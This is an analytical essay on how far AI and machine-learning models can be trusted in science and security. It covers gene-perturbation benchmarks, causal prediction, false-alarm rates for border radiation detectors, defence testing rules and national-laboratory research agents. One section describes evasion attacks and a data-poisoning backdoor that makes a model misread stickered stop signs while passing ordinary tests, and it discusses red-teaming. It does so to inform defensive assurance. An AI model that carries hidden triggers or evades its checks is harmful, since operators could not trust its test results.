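where a is the acceleration due to gravity at the present position. Two positions are therefore enough for a model that can calculate a. When Liu and colleagues gave a model only two, they could read the true force from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of 0.999, where 1 is perfect). When they gave it 100, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less well, at about 0.9.

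The model with 100 positions also predicted better, because a long record is less sensitive to noise. A developer choosing between the two on accuracy would have picked the one that represented forces less well. The choice could matter if a collision knocked a planet into a new orbit, since the longer record would still contain many positions from the old one. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based model would cope better with situations unlike its training data. But their own model was trained only on orbits around suns of the same mass, so it could not work out from two positions how a planet moves around a heavier sun.

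An assessor therefore can't infer the mechanism from accuracy, even when it exceeds 99.99%. Finding a representation of the force inside a network is not conclusive either, because the network may not use it.

### Switching genes up and down

Cell biologists perform thousands of interventions that can be used to test predictions, whereas no one can intervene on planets. They can raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene with CRISPR-based tools, then measure how thousands of other genes respond. In the usual design, cells take up the alterations more or less at random, so comparing altered with unaltered cells comes close to a randomised experiment. Several groups have built models to predict the results of such experiments.

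Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models, five of them foundation models, with deliberately crude alternatives. One dataset came from leukaemia cells in which experimenters had boosted 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, and then had to predict the other 62 pairs. The crude alternative simply added up the single effects:

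prediction for A and B together = y(A) + y(B) − y(neither)

where y is the logarithm of another gene's activity. If y is 5 in unaltered cells, 6 after boosting A and 5.5 after boosting B, the prediction for the pair is 6.5. This formula uses no data on pairs at all, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors.

The sum is wrong when two genes interact, so a model that had learned how genes regulate one another should do best in these cases. None of the seven models found interactions better than a baseline that assumed no gene's expression ever changed.

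Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then tested genes that the models had never seen altered. No deep model consistently beat a linear model, or even the average response of all the altered cells in the training data. The most reliable method was a linear model that took its description of each gene from alteration experiments on a different type of cell. Pretraining on large collections of unaltered cells gave only a small benefit. These results support the causal researchers' claim that data on interventions are more useful than observations for predicting interventions, but they are not evidence for causal graphs, because the most reliable method did not use one.

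The study covered four datasets, all from cancer cells. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) widened the comparison to 13 methods, 25 datasets and 24 measures of success. One deep model, PerturbNet, was best at identifying which genes respond, for unseen single-gene perturbations and for combinations. Predicting responses in a new cell type is harder and more useful, and no method did it consistently well.

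The choice of measure explains some of the disagreement in this field. Li and colleagues found that predicted and measured gene activity had a correlation above 0.95 in most datasets. Most genes barely respond to most alterations, so a model that predicts no change would also score well. When researchers score the predicted changes instead, the results look worse and more varied. *VCBench* (2026) reports that in one test two models got the direction of change right for about 81% of the affected genes but predicted changes less than 30% as large as the real ones. That may be good enough for choosing which gene to study next but not for estimating how strong a drug's effect will be. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* says it is still unsettled whether foundation models do better on measures chosen for a real use.

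Later work has not closed the gap. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) found that linear models outperformed deep ones on cell lines held out from training. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) offers an explanation, at least for one widely used design. Models of this design predict a new gene's effect accurately when it resembles responses in the training data, and simple methods can exploit the same resemblance. *The Delta Gap* (2026) suggests that accuracy depends heavily on identifying which known responses are most similar. Predictions from the responses that a model ranked most similar had a correlation of 0.21 with the measured changes, whereas using the responses that were actually most similar would have given 0.59.

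Weather models showed the same pattern. They did well on storms that were new to a region but similar to storms elsewhere. Such resemblance is useful for assurance if someone can measure it beforehand. The study of the decoder bottleneck found a score that picked out the accurate predictions in a new cell line, using a threshold set on other cell lines. A laboratory could use such a score to decide which predictions to act on, even if it doesn't know the mechanism.

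### Causes alone or every feature

Causal theory gives a reason for leaving information out of a model. If a model uses only the direct causes of an outcome, its predictions should hold wherever the mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same. Other features might predict well in one setting for reasons that do not apply in another.

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this on 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered several domains, such as regions or groups of people, so Nastl and Hardt could train a model in some domains and test it in others. One task was to predict whether a person had been diagnosed with diabetes, with racial groups as the domains. Of the 25 recorded features, they classed four as clear causes, including education and past smoking. Their longer list of 17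 arguable causes added features such as obesity, which diabetes may also influence. They classed another six features, such as high blood pressure, as effects of diabetes.

The main comparison used 42,000 trained models. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate in both old and new domains, allowing for statistical error. The causal models also didn't hold their accuracy better in new domains. In seven tasks they lost significantly more, and in seven they did little better than always giving the most common answer. Five tasks included features that were clearly effects of the outcome, and in all five, adding these to the causes improved accuracy in new domains. Effects can remain useful predictors when the domain changes. For example, diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure in every group, so high blood pressure remains a useful sign of diabetes.

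Nastl and Hardt also trained 468,000 models to check whether a few wrong labels could explain the result. They removed or added features one at a time and tried 500 random subsets for each task. Smaller sets beat the full one in only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Those sets all left out the skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause of getting it right.

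### Searching for relationships that stay the same

Developers who do not trust experts to label the causes can let an algorithm look for relationships that hold in every setting. The best-known method is invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. It is one form of the invariance penalty that the National Academies committee recommends. In essentially the form that *Domain Generalization for Time Series* (2026) gives, the developer solves

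minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w also minimises Rₑ(w∘Φ) in each setting e separately

Φ converts the raw inputs into a set of features, w converts the features into a prediction, and Rₑ is the average error in setting e. The condition after "where" requires the same w to be the best possible in every setting. Without it, this would be ordinary training on the pooled data. For the two laser facilities, a Φ that keeps both energy and capsule quality meets the condition, but one that keeps only energy does not. The exact condition is hard to compute, so programmers usually replace it with a penalty. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) describes a version in which the penalty grows as a fixed w gets further from the best one for each setting.

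Invariant risk minimisation has a poor record on real data. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz tested it and many other methods on image datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), and no method systematically beat ordinary training. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports results on images in four styles, from clip art to photographs. Ordinary training averaged 60.6% accuracy on an unseen style, and invariant risk minimisation averaged 58.0%. Nastl and Hardt tried it and four related causal methods on the eight of their tasks with enough domains. None improved on an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features, and those ordinary models did no better than ones trained on every feature.

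There are exceptions. Nastl and Hardt mention promising results for causal methods on photographs of wild animals. But they conclude that the burden of proof is now on supporters of causal methods to produce real benchmark data on which the methods succeed.

### How large a shift the theory needs

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in defence of causal methods in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They re-examined three of the 16 tasks, which had some of the widest gaps between causal and all-feature models, and found that many of the features labelled as causes had the least stable relationships with the outcome. When predicting income, for example, the relationships with race and place of birth varied greatly between domains. A true causal mechanism should not vary in this way, so they suspect wrong labels or unrecorded confounders. Many of the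 features not labelled as causes were stable, which gave models that included them an advantage.

They also showed by simulation when the theory should work. In its simplest form, the outcome is

y = x + s r + noise

where x is a cause with a fixed effect, r is a feature whose relationship with y can change, and s is the strength of that relationship. In the training data s is 1. If x, r and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1, a model trained on both features has an average squared error of 1 + (1 − s)² in a new setting, and a model trained on x alone has 1 + s².

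| Relationship in the new setting | Error using both features | Error using only the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (s = 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Half as strong (s = 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Gone (s = 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Reversed (s = −1) | 5 | 2 |

The unstable feature is worth including unless its relationship with the outcome loses more than half its strength. The causal model's advantage is in the worst case, where its error is 2 instead of 5. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict this theory, and that its assumptions probably don't hold in data like theirs. They also point out that if domains contain the same kinds of case in different proportions, the best predictor in one domain is the best in all of them. Moving from one region to another may change little more than those proportions, and it involves no intervention.

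This reply defends the theory better than the practice. Nastl and Hardt consulted published research and a medical practitioner before labelling features in subjects that scientists have studied for decades. If they still got many labels wrong, or if important causes were missing from the data, a laboratory with a new kind of detector is unlikely to do better. However, an adversary who knows which features a detector relies on can try to reverse them, and in that case the table's bottom row is the relevant one.

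### Predicting an outcome and changing it

All 16 comparisons measured accuracy, which is the wrong measure for choosing an action. High blood pressure helps identify people with diabetes, so a clinic should use it to decide whom to test. But it is an effect of the disease, so its value as a predictor is no reason to expect that lowering it would prevent diabetes. Similarly, the forecasts that scored best on the laser log overstated the benefit of raising the energy.

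Nastl and Hardt themselves name pneumonia as a case where causal prediction may be useful. In American hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than those without it, because doctors treated them more intensively. A model can use that pattern to forecast deaths accurately as long as the treatment continues. If a hospital used the forecasts to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would lose the care that had kept them alive.

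The gene benchmarks don't have this weakness, since they score the predicted effects of real interventions. But the cells take up alterations at random, so there is little confounding for a causal graph to help remove. Adjusting for confounders should help most when people chose the logged actions for their own reasons, as the laser operators did, and neither Nastl and Hardt's tasks nor the gene benchmarks test that case. Both also compare predictions rather than decisions, so they can't show whether a causal method has ever led a laboratory to a better experiment.

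### A test with withheld interventions

The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation in California, runs a public contest that has most of what a decisive test would need. Its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that models in the first round did not consistently beat naive baselines on every measure. The winning team added simple statistics from the training data to its neural network. Entrants also found they could raise one of the scores by making their predicted effects larger.

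Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a harder second round. The organisers lowered the activity of chosen genes in six cell lines and withheld the results. Teams received data on the unaltered cells and a list of the chosen genes, and had to predict how the cells responded. The organisers used three cell lines for a public leaderboard and the other three for the final ranking, which combined six measures so that no team could win by exploiting one.

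Illumina (2026), which makes gene-sequencing machines, won the Arc virtual cell competition and credited its Billion Cell Atlas, a very large dataset on altered cells. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the top seven teams all used real experiments to find their answers. This again suggests that data on interventions help. But teams could train on any data, so the ranking does not separate the value of a method from the value of its data.

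To settle the question, organisers would have to give the same data, including a log of actions that people chose, to a team using causal methods and a team using the best ordinary predictor. Both teams would register predictions of the action's effect in settings they had not seen. The organisers would then randomise the action in those settings and score the predictions. They should also score a simple average, because it has often done well.

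They should also score the decision that each prediction leads to. Suppose high-energy shots wear out the optics so fast that they are worthwhile only if they raise the success rate by at least 20 percentage points. A team using the laser model without capsule quality, which predicts a gain of 34 points, would recommend high energy. A team using the adjusted estimate of 10 points would correctly recommend against it. If the predictions had been 34 and 25 points, both teams would have recommended high energy despite their different methods.

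Distinguishing a 34-point effect from a 10-point effect takes fewer trials than distinguishing a 10-point effect from zero. With about 170 randomised shots, half at each energy, the measured effect would have a 95% chance of falling closer to the correct prediction. At NIF's rate of about ten full-scale fuel shots a year, that would take 17 years. Cell biologists could run such a test much sooner, as Arc's 2025 dataset alone covered 300 altered genes. Their experiments lack a log of human choices, but organisers could create the same problem by deleting records from part of a randomised experiment so that the alteration and the outcome appeared to share a cause. They would give both teams the remaining records from that part and score them on the part left intact.

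## What must be shown before AI informs a security decision?

Almost every lorry at a border is harmless, so it is hard to collect examples of what a smuggling-detection model should find. Researchers also cannot assign smugglers to lorries at random and measure what happens, as cell biologists can when they alter genes. *Artificial Intelligence for Scientific and High Performance Computing at Sandia* (Feddema, 2020) lists "little to no positives" among the features of Sandia's security work, along with data for which nobody knows the right answers. Some missions need a decision within milliseconds to minutes, yet Sandia still typically designs for "Five 9's" of reliability, which allows one failure in 100,000.

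In *Sandia's Trusted Artificial Intelligence Strategic Initiative*, Feddema (2021) reviewed the laboratory's missions one by one. Engineers who look for counterfeit or ageing weapon parts have very little data and no physical model of what they are looking for. Intelligence and cyber analysts face many high-consequence events a minute, and any AI they use must fit into a mature system without disrupting it. Military target recognition may be the hardest case. The examples are few and probably disguised, the data span several classification levels, and adversaries save their most distinctive tactics for war, so even a complete peacetime record would omit them.

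Secrecy also limits who can check a model. A Sandia paper, *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023), rates the training and evaluation data as critical for assessing a learned component, but says assessors typically receive documentation and the finished system. Sharing the model more widely is also risky, because someone who can query it many times may be able to work out which data it was trained on. A model trained on secret data may therefore have to be kept secret itself.

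### One alarm in a hundred

Suppose one lorry in 10,000 carries a radioactive source. A model raises an alarm for 99% of the lorries that carry one and for 1% of those that don't. In a million lorries, 100 have a source and the model detects 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms among the other 999,900. About one in a hundred of the 10,098 alarms is real.

In general,

P(source | alarm) = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

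where b is the base rate (the share of lorries with a source), d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The table shows what happens to a million lorries when one of these changes.

| Case | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Detection rate rises to 100% | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
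| False-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Sources are ten times rarer | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

A lower false-alarm rate would greatly help the officer decide which alarms to believe, whereas perfect detection would hardly help. The false-alarm rate is also easier to measure than the detection rate, because harmless lorries are plentiful. Measuring the detection rate requires trials with hidden sources, and supporting a figure of 99% takes about 300 trials without a miss. The base rate is the hardest of the three to establish, because seizure records include only the sources that were found, and officers mostly search lorries that already looked suspicious.

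A model whose alarms are 99% false can still be useful. An alarm makes a source a hundred times as likely, and no alarm lowers the chance to about one in a million. Whether that is good enough depends on what follows an alarm. If officers hold each flagged lorry for two hours, they cause about 200 hours of delay for every source they find. A quick second scan with the same error rates would leave 98 real alarms and 100 false ones if the two scans' errors were independent. They may not be, because some ordinary cargo, such as ceramics, is naturally radioactive and could set off both.

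Another approach is to use several specialised models and send each input to the one best suited to it. GTRI (2024), a research institute at Georgia Tech that works with the US National Security Agency, describes this approach and expects it to greatly reduce false positives. At the border, one model might handle food and another building materials.

### The person who checks the alarm

Agencies often rely on a person to review what a model flags. At the border, that person would see about 100 false alarms for every real one, and people are bad at finding rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The model flags 99 of every 100 sources, but officers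 who missed 30% of those would find only 69.

People may also rely too much or too little on a model's advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly too reluctant to follow its advice, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

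The participants were members of the public, and the researchers did not randomly assign how much they knew about AI. The study therefore can't show that a short training course would make officers over-rely on a model, though it is a reason not to assume that training would help. An agency could test this by giving its own officers cases with known answers, including some that the model gets wrong, and comparing their decisions with and without the model's advice. If officers using the model do no better than the model alone, their review delays decisions without making them safer.

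The officers also need evidence to review, such as the radiation spectrum and the cargo manifest, because a red light alone gives them no grounds for overruling it. How much to show them is still an open question. *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (Anderson, Stewart and colleagues, 2023), a report by researchers at four US national laboratories, describes a full probability distribution as desirable in principle but notes that users who process many cases may be unable to act on it.

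### When the smuggler chooses the test case

The 99% detection rate came from a particular mix of test cases. Suppose the testers put 99% of their hidden sources in ordinary packing and the other 1% behind a certain kind of shielding. If the model found every source in ordinary packing and none behind the shielding, it would score 99% on the test but miss every source from a smuggler who used that shielding.

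If q(s) is the share of test cases that use method s, and m(s) is the model's miss rate against that method, random sampling estimates the average

Σ q(s) × m(s)

A well-informed smuggler instead chooses the s with the largest m(s). More trials with the same mix would estimate the average more precisely but would not change the smuggler's chances. Reweighting restored the reactor model's coverage when operators ran the reactor hot more often, but it does not solve this problem because it requires knowing the future mix of cases, and here that mix depends on the model. When an agency learns to detect one kind of shielding, smugglers have a reason to switch to another.

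A smuggling gang could find a weakness without inside information by buying a similar detector and testing it in a warehouse. If each way of packing a source has an independent 5% chance of defeating the detector, a gang that tries 20 has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works. It can then use that method at every crossing where the agency has installed the same model.

Learned models add weaknesses that an adversary can exploit. The Sandia paper on embedded components describes evasion attacks, in which small changes to an input make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. In one published example, a patterned T-shirt hid its wearer from a program that detects people. In a subversion attack, the adversary tampers with the training data. For example, researchers trained a model to misread stop signs that had a particular sticker on them. Such a model can pass every test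 on ordinary signs because no test image has the sticker. The Sandia paper notes that defences against these attacks have had limited success.

Agencies therefore also use red teams, specialists who attack a system as an adversary would. A red team can prove that a weakness exists by finding it, but failing to find one does not give the probability that one exists. If five experts with a copy of the model fail to defeat it in a month, a foreign intelligence service with more people and more time may still succeed. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, advises assessors to be suspicious if they find no negative evidence at all, because "we probably haven't looked hard enough".

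Officers could also randomly search 1% of the lorries that raise no alarm. Smugglers can't predict random searches, so these might deter them, but they would reveal little about the model. With the original figures, only one source per million lorries gets past without an alarm, and the searches would have a 1% chance of finding it.

### Testing without the right answers

Analysts who look for secret weapons programmes have even fewer confirmed cases. Anderson and colleagues explain that the usual test on randomly withheld data is a poor guide for them because the events of interest are rare and the errors in the data are not random. Developers who repeatedly use the same small test set also leak information from it into the model. The laboratories have instead tested things related to the missing answer.

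Los Alamos tested foundation models on tasks with known answers, such as classifying scenes in satellite images from different parts of the world. A model that fails these tasks is unlikely to recognise a hidden enrichment plant. A model that succeeds has some of the necessary skills, but the test can't show how it would deal with a plant disguised as a warehouse.

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory studied whether a language model's uncertainty estimates were reliable. They trained the model to sort scientific abstracts into 60 disciplines, which could help analysts track nuclear research abroad. They compared three ways of estimating uncertainty, after adjusting them to have about the same calibration error.

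| Method | Accuracy | Coverage | Time to produce the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | 68.3% | 70.4% | 2.5 minutes |
| Hierarchical correlated belief matching | 67.3% | 79.5% | 1.5 minutes |
| Dropout | 68.7% | 83.3% | 217 minutes |

Coverage here is the share of abstracts for which the model's set of likely disciplines included the right one. It varied by 13 percentage points among methods with nearly the same accuracy and calibration. The method with the best coverage was more than 80 times slower than the others, which could rule it out for an analyst with a short deadline.

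Researchers at Oak Ridge compared a model's explanations with what experts expected. The model classified signals from spectrograms, which show how a signal's frequencies change over time, and experts expected it to rely on vertical stripes. One model did highlight vertical stripes, but it had been trained on everyday photographs and had classified the spectrogram as "curtains". An explanation can therefore look right to an expert even when the model cannot identify the signal.

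The same group reported that a modified model coped better with noise, with an accuracy of 41% at one noise level against 25% for the original. Every figure in their results is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that they used 32 signals at each level. If so, the modified model got 13 answers right and the original got 8, and these numbers are too small to establish much.

Anderson and colleagues also recommend monitoring models in use. If a model that usually flags 1% of images suddenly flags 5%, an analyst can tell that something has changed without knowing which images matter. Monitoring suits gradual changes, such as a new satellite camera. It is less likely to expose an adversary trying to make a secret site look normal.

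When the correct answer is missing, a government can sometimes create it by staging a test, as the NNSA did with its chemical explosion in Nevada. Hiding radioactive sources in lorries is a cheaper way to do the same. In both cases the testers know exactly what happened, but they also chose the method of concealment, so the results may not hold against an adversary who uses a different one.

### What the rules require

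The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets US policy for weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and for those that engage only targets an operator has selected. Both kinds must go through "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" and realistic testing. These measures must "provide sufficient confidence" that the weapons will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so an average over randomly chosen trials would not be enough.

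This version of the directive replaces the previous version's "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence". Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, calls the new wording a softer requirement. It is also easier to meet honestly, since no test can ensure success against an opponent who has not yet chosen a tactic. But the directive does not quantify "sufficient" and leaves the minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to the department's research and engineering office.

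Under the directive, testers must check that software updates have not degraded critical safety features. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, its targets or the expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but that waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on verification, validation and testing.

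The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, cyber tools or anything else that is not a weapon. It therefore doesn't cover a radiation detector, or a model that helps an analyst interpret satellite images, even if a commander later acts on the result.

*Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Department of Defense's testing manual for AI, requires testers to have an independent dataset that they do not share with developers. The data must represent real operations and include examples unlike the training data. These requirements address leakage and some kinds of distribution shift. The manual uses "validation" in the machine-learning sense when it describes datasets, so a model that has passed validation may not yet have been tested under realistic conditions.

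In a guidebook on developmental testing, the Department of Defense (2025) adds assurance cases, adversarial testing and monitors that run while a system operates. These address an adaptive opponent more directly than another held-out dataset would.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to every defence project that includes AI, whether or not it involves a weapon. It has sections on verification and validation and on assurance, and any action marked "must" is "a compulsory requirement". The cover note is less strict, describing the policy as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and "plan a route to compliance". The ministry declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because,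 it says, compliance depends on how a system does its task.

Nuclear regulators have mostly chosen to apply their existing rules to AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides, and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, though some areas could need clearer guidance. A company that wants a machine-learning model to control part of a reactor still has to make its safety case under requirements written with conventional equipment in mind.

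The NRC also wrote a joint paper on AI with its British and Canadian counterparts. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* reports that the paper covers, among other topics, managing a system according to its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. NucNet quotes the regulators' call for "the right balance of trust" between operators and AI. However, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC (2024) state that the paper does not represent "either requirements or guidance", so it gives inspectors no new standard to enforce.

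### The case for speed

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. In it, the department tells staff that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which officials must remove "blockers". A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech that month, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

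Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute, so the board could presumably waive parts of it, including the testing section, which the directive's own waiver does not cover. Operational testing of major weapons programmes is better protected because Congress requires it by statute.

The strategy has a serious argument behind it. Soldiers who wait for a better tool keep using a worse one, and an enemy may not wait. AI models also improve so quickly that a model could be out of date before a long test ends. The strategy calls for continuous experiments in the field, with feedback "within days not years", which could supply some of the realistic data that laboratories lack.

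Field use in peacetime is least informative about the failures that matter most. If adversaries keep their best tactics for war, as Feddema's 2021 presentation assumes, a target-recognition model could work well for years and fail soon after fighting starts. The strategy also measures success by speed of deployment, amount of use and effect on missions, but heavy use is weak evidence of quality if people tend to over-rely on a model's advice.

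### The cuts to the test office

The Pentagon had already reduced its capacity for independent testing. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after rifles had jammed in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests. The office oversees trials under realistic conditions and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, explains in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that such trials assess whether a weapon is useful in combat, not just whether it meets its technical specifications. Engineers make a similar distinction between validation and verification.

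The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo Hegseth signed on 27 May, cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. The memo justified this by saying that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

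GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) records the effects. The office had 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. A letter from members of Congress gives the starting figure as 126. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173, for several reasons. The auditors found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's ability to oversee programmes. Staff had to cover more programmes, some outside their expertise, and lost access to test data for about two months.

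Staff also told GAO that the cuts increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. Their office had lost most of its positions, and GAO did not identify a weapon that had failed as a result. Evidence of such a failure may take years to appear, and a smaller test office is less likely to find it. In the letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of Congress ask the Pentagon to reverse the cuts. They add that the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge the effects of the cuts.

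### Justified confidence

Critics of the strategy can draw on the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. Its chapter on trust, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, predicts that if systems routinely fail to work as designed, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them. On this view, testing speeds up adoption in the long run, because one public failure could delay a programme longer than a few months of trials would.

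The commission said that methods for testing traditional systems could not provide enough assurance for AI, and called for "an entirely new type" of testing, carried out continuously. It wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to supply standards and measures, and wanted every agency critical to national security to appoint a full-time senior official for responsible AI. It also wanted more research on how well people and AI systems perform together.

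Some of this happened. NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, and the Pentagon's 2024 manual and 2025 guidebook adopted several of the ideas about testing. But in December 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon's test policies did not consistently follow leading practices, such as involving testers early. By August 2026, according to the congressional letter, the department had addressed none of GAO's 13 recommendations. The Pentagon's written guidance on testing AI was better than in 2021, but its operational test office had fewer people to apply it.

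Both sides accept that slow, one-off testing suits AI badly, and their disagreement is partly about how much harm a failure would do. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a serious flaw, and a test would find 80% of such flaws. The test then has an 8% chance of preventing a failure, so it is worth the delay if a failure would do more than 12.5 times as much harm as the delay. A failure could easily do that much harm in a program that helps to select targets, but probably not in one that drafts routine letters.

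The 2026 strategy includes both kinds of use. One project gives leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff, and another develops AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The strategy calls for both projects to use the latest models within 30 days of their public release. A team that hid ten sources a day would need all 30 days to support a 99% detection rate, and would have to start again with the next model.

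Earlier access would give testers more time. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare described in October. If military testers could use that period, they would have about 60 days. They would also need to know what to test, but the Pentagon's 2024 manual focuses on models trained with labelled examples and excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature.

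## Can language models and research agents be assured in the same way?

Institutions other than the Pentagon also lack test procedures for generative AI. In 2025 the National Academies committee on foundation models concluded that methods like those for checking simulations "do not exist for, or map directly onto, foundation models". The conclusion covers large models trained on scientific data as well as language models, which learn by predicting text. It also affects research agents, in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as search engines, simulation codes and laboratory robots.

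### Why the usual checks do not fit

Engineers validate a simulation for the quantity they want to predict, but a foundation model has no single quantity of this kind. The committee points out that the same model might analyse the flow of coolant through a reactor and then map geographical risks, with little retraining. Good results on the coolant would be weak evidence that the maps are accurate, and nobody can list every future task.

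Another obstacle is that outsiders seldom know what a commercial language model was trained on. Without this information, they can't define the limits of its validation domain or rule out that the answers to their test questions were in the training data. Engineers who build a surrogate know which simulations it was fitted to, so they can check whether a new design resembles those simulations.

Companies also often keep a model's weights secret. Without them, a laboratory can't retrain the model from different starting points, as Jakeman and colleagues recommend, or keep using the version it tested after the company withdraws it. The Department of Energy launched an open models initiative in August 2026, according to its programme page *The Genesis Mission* (2025, since updated). Open weights would ease these problems but wouldn't give the model a fixed task.

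Finally, the output can change from run to run, because language models usually generate text partly at random and different computers round numbers differently. The committee proposes limiting how much the output may drift between runs. Such a limit is simple enough to set for a predicted temperature but harder for an experimental plan, because two plans with hardly a sentence in common may be equivalent, while two that differ by one digit in a dose may not be.

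Testing an agent's parts separately helps somewhat. If an agent looks up documents before it answers, developers can measure how often it finds the right document and how often it uses that document correctly. But they also have to test the whole agent, since a small mistake in an early step can cause errors in every later one.

The committee considers foundation models suitable now for exploratory science, surrogate modelling and advice to people, but would delay their use in control, protection and licensing until the Department of Energy has developed suitable methods and standards. On this advice, the director of the laser facility could ask a language model to suggest capsule designs, but should not yet let it operate the laser. The National Academies also recommend that people keep responsibility for oversight and validation, partly because AI systems can fail in ways that a person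 probably never would.

### Agents across the national laboratories

The United States is meanwhile putting agents to work on a large scale. President Trump's order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), told the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. Agents on the platform are to test hypotheses, automate research and evaluate experimental results. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), the aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade.

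The programme grew quickly in its first year. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* puts the early awards for the platform at $320 million. A call for research projects followed, with about $294 million available, and the Department of Energy says partners have pledged more than $800 million. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the programme had 297 projects by October 2026, including 12 larger ones that will share $159 million. One of the 12 will simulate and optimise the operation of the SPARC fusion machine. Another, led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, will develop AI to run particle accelerators autonomously, the kind of use the Academies' committee would delay.

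The agents rely on leading commercial models, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, so the laboratories have to deal with secret weights.

Trump's order sets few requirements for checking language models or research agents. It requires records of where data came from, a review of the standards that robotic laboratories need, and a yearly report on the platform's capabilities and results. It does not require anyone to validate a model or an agent before scientists rely on it. The yearly report must cover publications and measurable advances, but it need not cover how often the platform's answers were wrong.

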